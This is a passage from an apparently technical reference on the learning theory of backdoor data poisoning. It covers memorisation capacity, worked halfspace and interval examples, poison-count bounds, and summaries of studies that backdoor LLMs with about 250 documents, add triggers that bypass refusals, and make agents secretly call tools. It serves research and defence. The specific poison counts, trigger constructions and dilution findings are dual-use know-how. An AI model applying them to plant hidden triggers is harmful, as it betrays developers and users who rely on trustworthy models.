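A shorter argument gives a slightly stronger result. Both labels have positive probability, so the true boundary cuts through the interior of K. Any halfspace with a different boundary disagrees with h* on a region of positive volume inside K, and therefore makes mistakes on ordinary data. With unlimited ordinary data, h* is the only halfspace that remains possible, and it also gives the true label to marked inputs outside K. For halfspaces, K doesn't have to be convex. Ordinary data only need to fill a small full-dimensional ball around one point of the true boundary, because no other boundary divides that ball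 in the same way.

### Why the boundary itself has to be removed

If y could lie exactly on the true boundary, the last step of the proof would fail, because the segment from y to z would enter K₋ without passing through any interior points of K₊.

The capacity depends on how the class treats scores of 0. If they always count as positive, h* is still the only halfspace that agrees with h* on ordinary data with probability one, so the capacity stays at 0. But if the class also contains halfspaces that count 0 as negative, two classifiers can share the true boundary and disagree only on points that lie on it. The learner can then label the set of all boundary points either way, so the capacity is at least 1.

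An attacker who can move inputs exactly onto the boundary may succeed even with a fixed rule for ties. In the disc problem at the end of the last section, a patch moved every positive point to (0, 1), and an arbitrarily small tilt of the boundary was enough to mislabel that point. Removing the boundary rules out this attack, so the capacity is also 0 under the repaired definition.

### Too many sign changes on an interval

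In Example 13, ordinary inputs are uniform on the interval [0, 1]. The learner uses functions that change sign at most d times, so each function divides the interval into at most d + 1 pieces with alternating labels. A piece may be a single point. The true labeller has only s sign changes, but the learner doesn't know s and chooses a larger d to be safe. Manoj and Blum show that the capacity is at least (d − s)/2, rounded down.

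To prove this, they pick that many separate points inside the pieces of h*. Flipping the label of one such point adds two sign changes, one on each side of it. Flipping the labels of any combination of these points therefore leaves at most s + (d − s) = d sign changes, so the new function is still in the class. Single points have probability zero, so the new function agrees with h* on ordinary data with probability one.

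In an example with s = 1 and d = 3, the true label is −1 below 0.5 and +1 from 0.5 upwards. The learner can also use the function that matches the true label everywhere except at 0.8, where it is −1. This function has three sign changes, one at 0.5 and one on each side of 0.8, so the learner can give 0.8 either label and the capacity is at least 1.

The attacker uses a patch that moves every positive input to 0.8, and submits one patched input with the label −1. An ordinary input equals exactly 0.8 with probability zero, so a perfect fit is always possible. ERM must therefore return a function with a negative piece that contains 0.8 and fits between the nearest clean examples on either side. With 1,000 clean examples, the average distance between those two neighbours is about 0.002. More clean data shorten the negative piece but never remove it.

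The bound can be too low. For s = 1 and d = 3, the capacity is at least 3, because the learner can label the points 0, 0.5 and 1 in every way. Flipping the label at 0 or 1 adds only one sign change, because each of these points has neighbours on only one side. Flipping the label at 0.5 adds none, because the true function already changes sign there. The total number of sign changes therefore never exceeds three.

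For the same reason, the capacity is positive even when s = d = 1, where the bound gives 0. The learner can put the sign change just before or just after the point 0.5, so that point can have either label. Halfspaces have the same problem with ties. Removing the points where h* changes sign solves it, and a learner with d = s then has capacity 0.

### Gaps in the data and slack in the class

The examples are vulnerable for two different reasons. In the linear problem with unused directions, the learner needs all the flexibility it has within the data subspace, but ordinary data give no information about points outside that subspace. In the interval problem, ordinary inputs come arbitrarily close to every point, and the vulnerability arises because the class allows more sign changes than the learner needs.

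This difference affects how a learner can make a problem safer. A learner can close a gap by collecting more varied data. In the four-corner problem, for instance, ordinary inputs close to the true boundary on both sides would determine where it lies. A learner can also close a gap by using a smaller class. If it knows which directions are unused, it can set their weights to zero. In the interval problem, more varied data can't help because the data already cover everything, so the learner has to use a smaller class, at the risk of leaving out the true labeller.

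Neither a gap nor slack alone is always enough to allow a backdoor. In the one-score spam filter, scores above 3 never occur, but every threshold that fits ordinary mail labels them spam. The class of all functions on ten-bit strings has as much slack as possible, but its memorisation capacity is 0 when every string occurs with positive probability.

Slack creates capacity in the interval problem only because single points have probability zero. Suppose a computer rounds inputs to six decimal places. The value 0.8 then occurs about once in a million ordinary inputs, and the capacity for the patch that moves positives to 0.8 is 0. But 1,000 clean examples would almost certainly not include that value, so the attack would still work on a learner trained with them. A proof that a problem has zero capacity is therefore little evidence of safety unless we also know how much clean data the learner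 has.

### What "cannot" means for a finite sample

The following example is original to this reference. Ordinary inputs are uniform on a disc of radius 1 around the origin, and the learner uses halfspaces through the origin. A point is positive when x₁ > 0, so the true boundary is the vertical axis. A patch moves every positive point to one spot on the edge of the disc, on the positive side and at a small angle θ from the boundary. The attacker submits m copies of this spot with the label −1.

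To label the spot negative, the learner has to turn the boundary by slightly more than θ. The turned boundary and the true one enclose two wedges, one at the top of the disc and one at the bottom. Each wedge covers an angle θ out of 2π, so together they contain a share θ/π of ordinary inputs. The turned classifier mislabels all of these inputs, so the capacity for this patch is 0 whenever θ is positive.

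If none of the n clean examples falls in the double wedge, a turned boundary fits all the data perfectly, and the attack succeeds with a single poisoned example. The probability of this is (1 − θ/π)ⁿ. For θ = 0.001, the double wedge contains about 0.03% of ordinary inputs:

| Clean examples | Probability that all miss the double wedge | Average number inside it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.3 |
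| 10,000 | 0.04 | 3.2 |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹⁴ | 32 |

This provably safe problem is usually vulnerable to one poisoned example when the learner has 1,000 clean examples. The learner needs about 14,500 clean examples to reduce the probability of a perfect fit to 1%.

A clean example in the double wedge rules out a perfect fit, but it may not stop the attack, because ERM minimises total errors. Suppose the double wedge contains k clean examples. A classifier that labels the spot correctly makes at least m errors, one for each poisoned copy, while the best classifier that labels it negative makes k. If m is larger than k, ERM chooses a classifier that labels the spot negative, and the marked inputs get the attacker's label.

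With 100,000 clean examples, 50 poisoned ones are usually enough, because the double wedge contains only about 32 clean examples. The attack violates the perfect-fit condition, so it doesn't count as a success in Manoj and Blum's framework. But the training error is only about 0.03%, so a learner who expects a little noise would hardly notice it.

With a million clean examples, the attacker needs more than about 318 poisoned ones, and with ten million, more than about 3,180. This number grows with n because the capacity is zero. When the capacity is positive, a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough however much clean data the learner collects. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) find similar growth for a linear learner on Gaussian data that vary in every direction, where the attacker must poison a fixed share of the training set to plant a trigger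 of fixed strength.

The attacker can make the attack easier by choosing a smaller angle. With θ = 0.000001, the probability that none of 100,000 clean examples falls in the double wedge is 0.97. Enough clean data stops the attack for any fixed patch, but no single amount works for all patches. An attacker who can guess the size of the training set may therefore still succeed with one poisoned example. A fixed amount of clean data protects the learner only if marked inputs have to stay some minimum angle away from the boundary.

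If inputs may leave the disc, an additive trigger can have almost the same effect as the spot on the edge, which may seem artificial. The trigger (0, 1000) is parallel to the true boundary, so it preserves all labels. Seen from the origin, every marked positive point then lies within an angle of 0.001 of the boundary. Turning the boundary by slightly more than this mislabels all of them and causes the same error on clean inputs as before. An attacker who can use longer triggers needs fewer poisoned examples.

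### Resistance that comes from the learner

Capacity describes what can happen to a learner that uses ERM. Even on a linear problem with positive capacity, the learner from the earlier section that checks the margin γ can resist an attack. It requires a weight vector of length at most 1/γ that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Such a vector exists for clean data, because the true weights meet both conditions when scaled to length 1/γ. But if the attacker moves inputs by at most γ, then with high probability no vector meets both conditions on a training set with enough clean and poisoned examples (Theorem 6 in Manoj and Blum's paper).

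Let the target label be +1, and suppose for contradiction that some vector ŵ meets both demands. A generalisation bound for short weight vectors implies that ŵ gives most ordinary inputs a score of at least 1 on the correct side, and most marked negatives a score of at least 1. Some negative input must therefore score −1 or less without the patch and 1 or more with it. Since ŵ has length at most 1/γ, the patch must shift that input by at least 2γ, which is twice what the attacker may use.

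Guaranteeing that such an input exists requires a slightly stronger condition than the one in the published proof. Manoj and Blum require ε_clean + ε_adv < 1, and Manoj repeats this in his thesis. But the errors on ordinary inputs could all fall on negative ones, so the condition should be ε_clean/p + ε_adv < 1, where p is the probability of a negative input. This doesn't affect the theorem, because both error rates can be arbitrarily small.

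If the two labels are equally common, however, error rates of 0.3 are small enough. The theorem requires on the order of (R²/γ² + log(1/δ))/ε² examples in each group, where R is again the largest distance of an ordinary point from the origin. For ε = 0.3, R²/γ² = 5 and δ = 0.05, this is about 90 clean and 90 poisoned examples, times an unspecified constant. The number of dimensions doesn't appear in the formula, so unused directions don't increase the number of examples needed.

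If there are only a few poisoned examples, the learner may still find a vector that meets both requirements. But with enough clean data, that vector gives most ordinary negatives a score of −1 or less. Adding a trigger shorter than γ raises the score by less than 1, so these inputs are still classified as negative. The learner therefore either detects a problem or ends up with a classifier that labels most marked negatives correctly.

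In the three-dimensional example, where the margin is 1, the backdoored weights (1, 0, 4) have length 4.1, far above the limit of 1. Limiting the length alone would not rule out the backdoor, because scaling the weights down to (0.2, 0, 0.8) reduces their length to about 0.82 without changing the label of any input. But the scaled weights give an ordinary point with x₁ = 1 a score of only 0.2, so they fail the second demand.

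The learner also needs a fairly accurate estimate of the margin. Suppose it has only a lower bound of 0.5, and so accepts weight vectors up to length 2. The attacker uses the trigger (0, 0, 1.74), which is orthogonal to w* and so preserves all true labels. The weights (1, 0, √3) have length 2 and put every ordinary point on the correct side with a score of at least 1 in absolute value. They also give every marked negative a score of at least −2 + 1.74 · √3, or about 1.01. The poisoned data therefore pass the check, and the learner gets a backdoored classifier.

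Many learners add a penalty for long weight vectors to the training loss instead of limiting the length of w, and a sufficiently long poisoned example can overcome this penalty. Peinemann and colleagues consider a linear classifier that minimises ½‖w‖² plus C times the total hinge loss, which penalises every training example whose score is below 1 on the correct side. If the attacker knows an unused direction, one poisoned point along it with length greater than 1/√C is enough to plant the backdoor. For C = 0.01, a length greater than 10 is enough. The attacker may then need an even longer trigger at test time to flip the classifier's output on ordinary inputs.

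A stronger penalty means a smaller C, so the attacker must use a longer poisoned point. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) studies the effect of such penalties by measuring how quickly a classifier learns a backdoor as poisoned examples are gradually added to its training. Two learners with the same data and hypothesis class can learn a backdoor at different speeds, even though their memorisation capacity is the same.

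## How many poisoned examples an attacker needs

In Manoj and Blum's theorems, the number of poisoned examples an attacker has to submit comes from the sample-size guarantee for learning, which depends on the VC dimension, the tolerated error rate ε_adv and the failure probability δ. Memorisation capacity doesn't give this number. It is about whether a backdoor attack exists and how many independent backdoors one classifier can hold.

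### The bound in the theorem

If the capacity for patched sets is at least 1, the attack succeeds with a number of poisoned examples of order

(VC(H) + log(1/δ)) / ε_adv.

Halfspaces through the origin in 100 dimensions have VC dimension 100. Suppose an attacker wants a 99% chance that the classifier will mislabel at least 95% of marked inputs. Then ε_adv = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, and the expression equals (100 + 4.6)/0.05, or about 2,100, times a constant that Manoj and Blum don't state. The extra factor of log(1/ε) that ERM can need in general raises the 2,100 to about 6,100. Most of the total comes from the VC dimension, so reducing δ to 0.0001 adds only about 92 to the 2,100.

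The capacity doesn't appear in the formula, so the bound is the same 2,100 poisoned examples whether these halfspaces have capacity 1, as they do when ordinary data fill a ball in a 99-dimensional subspace, or capacity 90, as they do when the subspace has 10 dimensions. For ten backdoors at once, log(1/δ) becomes log(10/δ), which raises the bound for each backdoor from 2,100 to about 2,140 and makes the total about 21,400.

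The amount of clean data doesn't appear either, because ERM has to fit the poisoned examples however rare they are. The same 2,100 examples make up 2.1% of a training set of 100,000 and 0.0021% of a training set of 100 million. If the capacity is zero, though, the number of poisoned examples has to grow with the clean sample, as in the double-wedge example. In their introduction, Peinemann and colleagues wrongly list Manoj and Blum's result among those that require an attacker to poison a large or constant share of the data. Later in the paper, they correctly describe it as a result about a constant number of examples.

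Manoj and Blum write the bound with the symbol Ω, which usually marks a lower bound, but they prove only that a sample of at least this size is enough, not that a smaller one fails.

### How far the true number can differ from the bound

The attack needs the fewest poisoned examples when the patch maps every input to a single point. All marked inputs are then identical, so any classifier that fits one poisoned example mislabels all of them. One example is therefore certain to be enough, whatever the VC dimension, as it was when the spammer rewrote every message to have a score of 0.5.

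In the three-dimensional linear example, one example may not be enough. Negative points have a first coordinate between −2 and −1, and the trigger is (0, 0, 1). Suppose the learner already has the first two weights right, at 1 and 0, and the attacker submits only (−1.5, 0.7, 1) with the label +1. ERM may return a third weight of 1.51. The backdoor then fails on every marked negative whose first coordinate is below −1.51, which is 49% of them if the coordinates are spread evenly. The attacker would do better with a point whose first coordinate is −2, but the framework requires examples to be drawn at random.

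With m random poisoned examples, the backdoor for this problem can fail on more than 5% of marked negatives only if none of the examples comes from the 5% farthest from the boundary. The probability of this is 0.95ᵐ, which falls below 1% at m = 90, so 90 examples are enough for 99% confidence.

The same calculation works in any number of dimensions if the learner has enough clean data to determine its weights within the data subspace. A fixed trigger adds the same amount to the score of every marked input, so the poisoned examples only have to determine that one amount. With that much clean data, 90 poisoned examples are enough in the 100-dimensional problem. The theorem's bound is higher partly because it also covers learners with little or no clean data, which haven't determined any of their weights.

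An attack can also need many poisoned examples when the capacity is high. In the earlier table's ten-bit example, ordinary strings end in 0 and the learner can use every function. Suppose the first bit gives the true label and the attacker's patch changes the last bit to 1. Then 256 marked strings have the true label that the attacker wants to change. The learner can label each of them separately, so ERM may give the correct label to any marked string that the attacker hasn't submitted. With random draws, the attacker needs about 770 examples to cover 95% of them. The capacity here is 512, but a backdoor takes far more poisoned examples than in the linear problem, because the label of one marked string gives the learner no information about the labels of the others.

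### One example against a learner that keeps weights small

Peinemann and colleagues prove that one poisoned example can be enough even when marked inputs vary. For linear classification, they assume the learner described at the end of the previous section, which minimises ½‖w‖² plus C times the total hinge loss. Their result doesn't apply to every ERM learner. The attacker draws a random direction and submits one artificial point x_p in that direction, with length r and label +1.

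The attacker only has to know the number n of clean examples, an upper limit R on their length, the training algorithm and C, and an upper limit B on the size of the scores. In the 2026 revision of the paper, the attack works with high probability if

r > ½ · (nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C)).

Here τ bounds how closely x_p lines up with the clean data. With high probability, the cosine of the angle between x_p and each clean example is less than τ in absolute value. In high dimensions, τ can be small because a random direction is nearly perpendicular to most others.

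The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the learner's best weight vector w gives x_p a score below 1. The hinge loss then penalises x_p.
2. Consider how the total loss changes as w moves in the direction of x_p. The penalty on long weights contributes less than 1 to the rate of change, the clean examples together contribute at most CnτRr, and the poisoned example contributes −Cr².
3. If r exceeds the bound, the sum of these terms is negative. Moving w towards x_p would therefore reduce the loss, so w was not the best weight vector.

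The trained classifier must therefore give x_p a score of at least 1. At test time the attacker adds B · x_p to an input, which raises its score by at least B. No clean input has a score below −B, so every input with the trigger gets the label +1.

In an unused direction, the clean examples contribute nothing, and the bound reduces to the length 1/√C from the previous section. In other directions, the clean examples can all counteract the poisoned one, so an attacker who uses only one poisoned example has to increase its length roughly in proportion to n. For 1,000 images with 784 pixels each, τ has to be about 0.16 for 99% confidence. If R and C are both 1, the poisoned example then has to be about 160 times as long as the longest possible clean image. For 10,000 images, it has to be more than 1,700 times as long.

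The three-dimensional problem shows why the type of learner matters. Let C = 1 and let the attacker submit (0, 0, 1.1) with the label +1. The learner that keeps weights small sets the third weight to 1/1.1, or about 0.91, so that this point has a score of exactly 1. The longer trigger (0, 0, 2.2) then adds 2 to every score. If the negative points have scores between −2 and −1, they all get the label +1, since a score of 0 counts as positive. A learner that only counts errors has to give the poisoned point a positive score, but the score can be tiny. With a third weight of 0.01, for example, the same trigger would add only 0.022.

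### Where the one-example attack leaves the framework

Manoj and Blum require the trigger to preserve true labels, but Peinemann and colleagues don't. This difference may not matter when the trigger lies in an unused direction, because a trigger orthogonal to the true weights w* preserves the labels anyway. Even then, Peinemann and colleagues let the test-time trigger be longer than the training trigger, which Manoj and Blum's framework doesn't allow.

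A long trigger in a random direction can change the true label of the inputs it marks. Suppose the true labeller is a halfspace through the origin with normal vector w*. In 784 dimensions, a random trigger of length 160R typically moves an input by about 160R/√784, or 5.7R, along w*. Every clean input is within R of the boundary, so a shift of this size puts them all on the same side. For half of all random directions, that is the side with the target label. The backdoored classifier then labels marked inputs correctly, so there is no attack under the framework's definition.

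Peinemann and colleagues don't study whether a defender could spot the poisoned example, and one 160 times as long as any clean image would be easy to find. Much shorter ones were enough in their experiments, which covered five classification tasks and two regression tasks with between about 1,000 and 50,000 training examples. On spam emails, small photographs (CIFAR-10) and voice recordings from Parkinson's patients, the poisoned example was no longer than the longest clean one. The test-time trigger was also no longer than the longest clean example on the spam data, but about four times as long on CIFAR-10.

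In all the classification tasks, the poisoned models gave the attacker's label to every test input with the trigger. Their accuracy on clean inputs sometimes fell slightly. Regression is harder to attack because the attacker has to make the model output a particular number, not just the right sign. The regression theorem therefore assumes the attacker can also query the trained model, and the attack was less accurate without these queries.

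The classification experiments included neural networks with three or five hidden layers of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. The theorem for these networks assumes that the layers are very wide, that training leaves the weights fairly close to their random starting values, and that the units have no bias terms. The poisoned example doesn't stay nearly perpendicular to the clean ones inside the network, because one wide ReLU layer with random weights raises the cosine of the angle between two perpendicular inputs from 0 to about 0.32. But Peinemann and colleagues bound how much each layer changes the lengths of inputs and the angles between them. These bounds limit how strongly the clean examples can counteract the poisoned one, so the attacker can again make the poisoned example long enough to outweigh them.

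Without bias terms, multiplying an input by a positive number α multiplies the network's output by α too. So for a network f,

f(x + αx_p) = α · f(x_p + x/α).

As α grows, x/α becomes negligible, and the output takes the sign that the network learned for x_p. The trigger works because it is much larger than the original input. If the input is a photograph, a person might no longer be able to tell what it shows, so the requirement that the true label stay the same has no clear meaning.

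### A constant number of documents in language models

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, ran a much larger test of whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Larger models got more text, at a standard ratio of about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document was the beginning of an ordinary document, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens.

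They scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents through the training data and trained 72 models in all. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity, a measure of how hard text is to predict, by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded at every model size with 250, where the final increase was above 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

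The larger models in this comparison also trained on more clean data, so they might have offset the dilution by learning the backdoor from fewer examples. To separate the two effects, Souly and colleagues also trained the models with 600 million and 2 billion parameters on half and on twice the usual amount of text. The number of poisoned documents again mattered more than their share. They also resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. With poisoned shares between 0.1% and 5%, success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

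These results agree with Manoj and Blum's theorem, since a constant number of poisoned examples was enough as the clean data grew. But the theorem doesn't explain why the number was about 250. Suppose the VC dimension of the largest model is no more than its number of parameters, 13 billion. For ε_adv = 0.05, the bound is then 260 billion poisoned examples, times the unstated constant. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* also notes that such bounds are loose for language models. If the VC dimension grows at least in proportion to the number of parameters, the bound should be more than 20 times as high for the largest model as for the smallest, but 250 documents were enough for both.

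The experiments also don't show that the problem has positive capacity in Manoj and Blum's sense. Their theory is about classifiers with two labels, and nobody has measured the capacity of these models. If the trigger phrase occurred naturally, followed by normal text, in one out of every ten billion documents, a suitable version of the capacity for this trigger would be zero. The attacker would then eventually need more poisoned documents as the clean data grew, but none of these training sets is large enough to show that increase.

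The experiments and the theory disagree about whether clean data can remove a backdoor. ERM doesn't depend on the order of the training data, and if the capacity is positive, no amount of clean data removes the backdoor. But language models learn by many small updates, and later updates can undo earlier ones. Souly and colleagues found that the German backdoor in Pythia slowly weakened when they continued training on clean text. When they instead trained the poisoned model to answer German questions in English, the attack's success rate fell almost to zero. So they haven't shown that a backdoor from 250 documents would survive the further training companies do before releasing a model.

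The attack also needed more poisoned examples when many of them were in the same batch, the group of examples that a model processes before each update. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data.

Seddik and Seddik offer a possible explanation for the weak effect of dilution. In their simplified model, if the poisoned share falls by a factor of 100, an attacker needs a trigger ten times as strong against a linear learner, but only about three times as strong against a learner that adapts its features to the data. Dilution is therefore a weaker defence for the second learner, but this doesn't prove that a constant number of poisoned examples is enough when the trigger's strength is also constant.

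### Fine-tuning, and why the number varies

Attackers can also poison the smaller data sets that developers use to fine-tune a trained model. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger phrase followed them. They also taught GPT-3.5-turbo the switch to German. In both cases they varied the size of the data set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. For the language switch, 50 to 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80% at every size.

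For Llama, Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to the results in which the required number of poisoned examples grows like log log n, where n is the size of the training set. Under this formula, a training set 100 times as large requires three or four more poisoned examples. They warn that other formulas could fit equally well, and growth this slow is hard to distinguish from none.

The training algorithm's settings had a larger effect. With 1,000 training examples, reducing GPT-3.5-turbo's learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. The VC bound has no term for the learning rate, which controls the size of each update.

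Later fine-tuning studies found very different thresholds. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 training runs on Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, for a backdoor that makes an AI agent secretly call a software tool. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, and success became common only from about 1,000. The share of poisoned data again didn't determine success, since 750 examples didn't reliably work even when they made up 49% of the training set. Close to the threshold, the outcome depended on the random seed. The attacker also had to leave enough clean examples for the model to learn to behave normally when the trigger was absent.

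*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports much lower numbers for LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. It took 23 poisoned examples to produce a reliable backdoor in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and 15 or fewer in a related model with 7 billion. If the larger model has the higher VC dimension, this is the opposite of what the bound would suggest.

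Such differences may arise partly because some backdoors are harder to learn than others. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* compares two rules for recognising a trigger, which have the same form and each use a secret key, in experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models could learn the backdoor when the key was a single secret position in the input. Recovering a completely random key from examples is equivalent to a problem that cryptographers believe to be infeasible, and the attack with such a key did no better than chance with the same number of poisoned examples.

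Manoj and Blum's theorem puts no limit on computing time, so a learner that carried out true ERM could find such a rule if its hypothesis class contained it. Real training has limited computing time, so it may fail to learn a backdoor that exists in principle, however many poisoned examples the attacker adds.

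## Real data and neural networks, where a yes-or-no measure is too coarse

Whether a problem has positive capacity can depend on details of the data that nobody can observe. A tiny amount of noise can reduce a positive capacity to zero, even though an attack is no harder than before.

In the three-dimensional example, ordinary data lie in the plane x₃ = 0, |x₁| is between 1 and 2, the true label is the sign of x₁, and the trigger is (0, 0, 1). Suppose the instrument recording x₃ adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Ordinary inputs can now have any value of x₃, though they may almost never reach the values of marked inputs. Every halfspace with the backdoor therefore mislabels some ordinary inputs, and the capacity is 0. The repaired capacity is also 0, because no sequence of halfspaces brings the errors on ordinary and marked inputs to zero together.

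The weights (1, 0, 3) show how little this can matter. If |x₁| is spread evenly between 1 and 2, these weights mislabel ordinary inputs exactly as often as the backdoor fails on marked negatives:

| Noise σ | Capacity | Error rate of (1, 0, 3), on ordinary and on marked inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | at least 1 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0 | below 10⁻²⁴⁰ |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.003% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 5.6% |

The capacity is the same whether σ is 0.01, 0.1 or 0.3, but the attacker needs more poisoned examples as σ grows. With σ = 0.01, a learner will never see a clean example that conflicts with the backdoor. With σ = 0.1, a million clean examples contain about 34 conflicting ones, so a few dozen poisoned examples are enough to outnumber them. With σ = 0.3, the attacker has to submit about 6 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones.

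If the instrument discards readings beyond 20 standard deviations, the learning problem with σ = 0.01 has positive capacity again, because (1, 0, 3) then makes no errors. We couldn't tell from any data set whether the instrument does this. A measure that works for real data has to change gradually as the noise grows.

### Bounds that change smoothly with the data

Wang and colleagues provide such a measure. In their model, the attacker poisons each training example with probability ρ by adding the trigger η and setting the label to 0, whatever the true class. The trigger is allowed to change an input's true label. The learner estimates the probability that an input has label 1. An attack succeeds if the poisoned model's average loss on ordinary inputs and its average loss on inputs with the trigger are each at most a constant times a clean model's loss on ordinary inputs.

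Their main theorem bounds these two losses in terms of r and q. The first, r, is the learner's average loss on the poisoned mixture itself. The second, q, is the probability that an ordinary input lies more than a quarter of the trigger's length away from its class mean, measured along the trigger's direction. (If this probability differs between the classes, q is the larger one.) When the loss is the absolute difference between the estimated and the correct probability, the theorem gives

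- loss on ordinary inputs ≤ (r + q) / (1 − ρ),
- loss on marked inputs ≤ (r + q) / ρ.

The theorem assumes that the density of each class falls in every direction away from its mean. It also requires the trigger to be at least four times as long as the distance between the class means, measured along the trigger's direction. A trigger perpendicular to the line between the means always meets this requirement.

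The term r usually shrinks as the learner collects more data, but q doesn't. Where marked and ordinary inputs overlap, even a perfect learner has to compromise between the attacker's label and the true one, and q limits how large this overlap can be. A second theorem gives lower bounds on both losses. These bounds depend on the density of the data one trigger's length from a class mean, so an attacker can't avoid the loss caused by overlap by poisoning more cleverly.

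In the noisy example, a quarter of the trigger's length is 0.25. For σ = 0.01, this is 25 standard deviations, and q is below 10⁻¹³⁶. For σ = 0.1, it is 2.5 standard deviations, and q is about 1.2%. This is far above the 0.003% error rate in the table because the bound uses only a quarter of the trigger's length, but q does change smoothly with the noise.

For a trigger of fixed length, q is smallest in the direction in which the density falls fastest. If the data are Gaussian, this is the direction of smallest variance. Let σ be the standard deviation in that direction and s the trigger's length. Then q is at most 2·exp(−s²/(32σ²)). If a clean model's loss falls like n^(−γ), the attacker needs q to fall at least as fast, which is the case, apart from a small constant, when

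s² ≥ 32γσ² · ln n.

The required length therefore grows like √(ln n), and Wang and colleagues prove that attacks with much shorter triggers fail. Going from a thousand to a million training examples doubles ln n, which makes the required trigger about 1.4 times as long. The length is also proportional to σ, so it approaches zero as the data flatten into a subspace. This is why a trigger of any length works in a direction the data don't use.

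However, with σ = 0.01 and a trigger of length 1, the attack "fails" in this sense only once the clean model's loss is so low that an overlap of less than 10⁻¹³⁶ matters. Wang and colleagues' definition of success has the same weakness as the capacity, because it describes what happens as the amount of data grows without limit. Their bounds for a fixed sample size are more useful.

Excess capacity still matters in this account because it affects r. In the Gaussian theorem, Wang and colleagues assume that the learner's loss on the poisoned mixture falls as fast as a clean model's loss on clean data. This is reasonable for very flexible methods such as nearest neighbours, but a restricted learner may be unable to fit the mixture. The one-score spam filter, for example, can't pass messages with very high scores and still block ordinary spam, so r stays large for an attack that needs it to do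 both. The bounds replace the yes-or-no question about gaps in the data with a graded one, and assume that the class has slack.

They are also of little use for very small amounts of poison, because the bound for marked inputs has ρ in the denominator. Wang and colleagues leave open when an attack can succeed as ρ goes to zero, and conjecture that the answer depends on the learning algorithm as well as the data. With k nearest neighbours, for instance, poisoned examples must form a majority of the k examples closest to a marked input. If k grows with the amount of data, no fixed number of poisoned examples is enough, however far the marked inputs are from ordinary ones.

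The 2023 experiments were small. One used 100 training points from two Gaussian classes with means (−3, 0) and (3, 0), poisoned 20% of them, and tested triggers of three lengths at five angles. Longer triggers worked better, and the best angle was perpendicular to the line between the class means. This was also the direction of smallest variance, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two properties mattered. On CIFAR-10, raising the pixel value of a square patch from 15 to 30 out of 255 increased the share of marked images that the network gave the attacker's label from 87% to 99%.

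Wang and colleagues describe a similar, earlier idea, the adaptability hypothesis, which Xian and colleagues proposed in 2023. According to this hypothesis, a good backdoor attack hardly changes the model's predictions on ordinary inputs, and the attacker can do this by placing marked inputs where ordinary ones are very unlikely. This is close to Manoj and Blum's requirement that marked inputs be irrelevant, except that ordinary inputs need only be very unlikely there, not impossible. Like memorisation capacity, the hypothesis doesn't quantify how well a particular attack will work.

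### When a stronger training trigger weakens the attack

Under Wang and colleagues' bounds, a longer trigger always helps the attacker, because the trigger is the same in training and at test time. Flynn and colleagues found that, for linear models that penalise large weights, strengthening only the training trigger makes attack success peak and then decline. Their theory explains the peak and predicts that clean accuracy rises with the strength of the training trigger.

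The model has two Gaussian classes, with means μ and −μ and the same covariance. The attacker takes negative examples making up a share φ of the training set, adds α times a unit vector v to each, and changes their labels to positive. The theory covers the case where the number of examples is comparable to the number of dimensions, whereas classical theory assumes far more examples than dimensions.

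The peak is easiest to derive for squared loss. If the trigger is unrelated to the class means, the weight that the model puts on the trigger direction is approximately

aα / (b + cα²),

where a, b and c don't depend on α. With a weak trigger, the poisoned examples barely stand out from the others and the weight grows in proportion to α. With a strong trigger, a small weight is enough to give the poisoned examples the score the loss asks for, so the weight falls like 1/α. The maximum is at α = √(b/c). At test time, the attacker adds a trigger of fixed length, and its effect is that length times the weight.

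Suppose that μ has length 1, the data have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, the sample is very large and the penalty is negligible. The formula then gives 4.5 as the most damaging length for the training trigger when 5% of the data is poisoned, and 10 when 1% is poisoned. If the standard deviation along the trigger is 0.1 instead, the most damaging length at 5% drops to 0.45. The weight at the peak is then ten times as large, so a test trigger of a given length has ten times the effect, which is why low-variance directions are the most damaging.

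A stronger trigger raises clean accuracy by restoring weight on the real difference between the classes. Poisoned examples look like negatives apart from the trigger, so their false labels reduce this weight. The reduction is smaller when the trigger is stronger, because the model can use the trigger to fit these examples. With unlimited data, this would not affect accuracy, because multiplying all the weights by the same factor changes no predicted labels. With limited data, the learned weights also contain random errors, which matter less when the weight on the real signal is larger. For two CIFAR-10 classes with about a third as many dimensions as examples, the random errors accounted for 20% of the variance in the model's scores, and the trigger for less than 0.5%.

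Flynn and colleagues ran their ResNet-18 test on the same two classes, with a 2 × 2 pixel patch in one corner and a fixed test strength of 0.5, and averaged the results over 25 runs. They saw the peak in attack success, and clean accuracy again rose with the training strength. When they replaced the patch with triggers along different directions of the data, those in low-variance directions were the most effective. These results cover only one architecture on a two-class problem.

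These results refine the idea of a gap in the data. A direction in which the data vary little is nearly unused, and the less they vary, the more an attacker gains. However, memorisation capacity can't predict the peak, because the peak comes from the loss function and the penalty, and the capacity depends on neither.

### What goes wrong with the theory for neural networks

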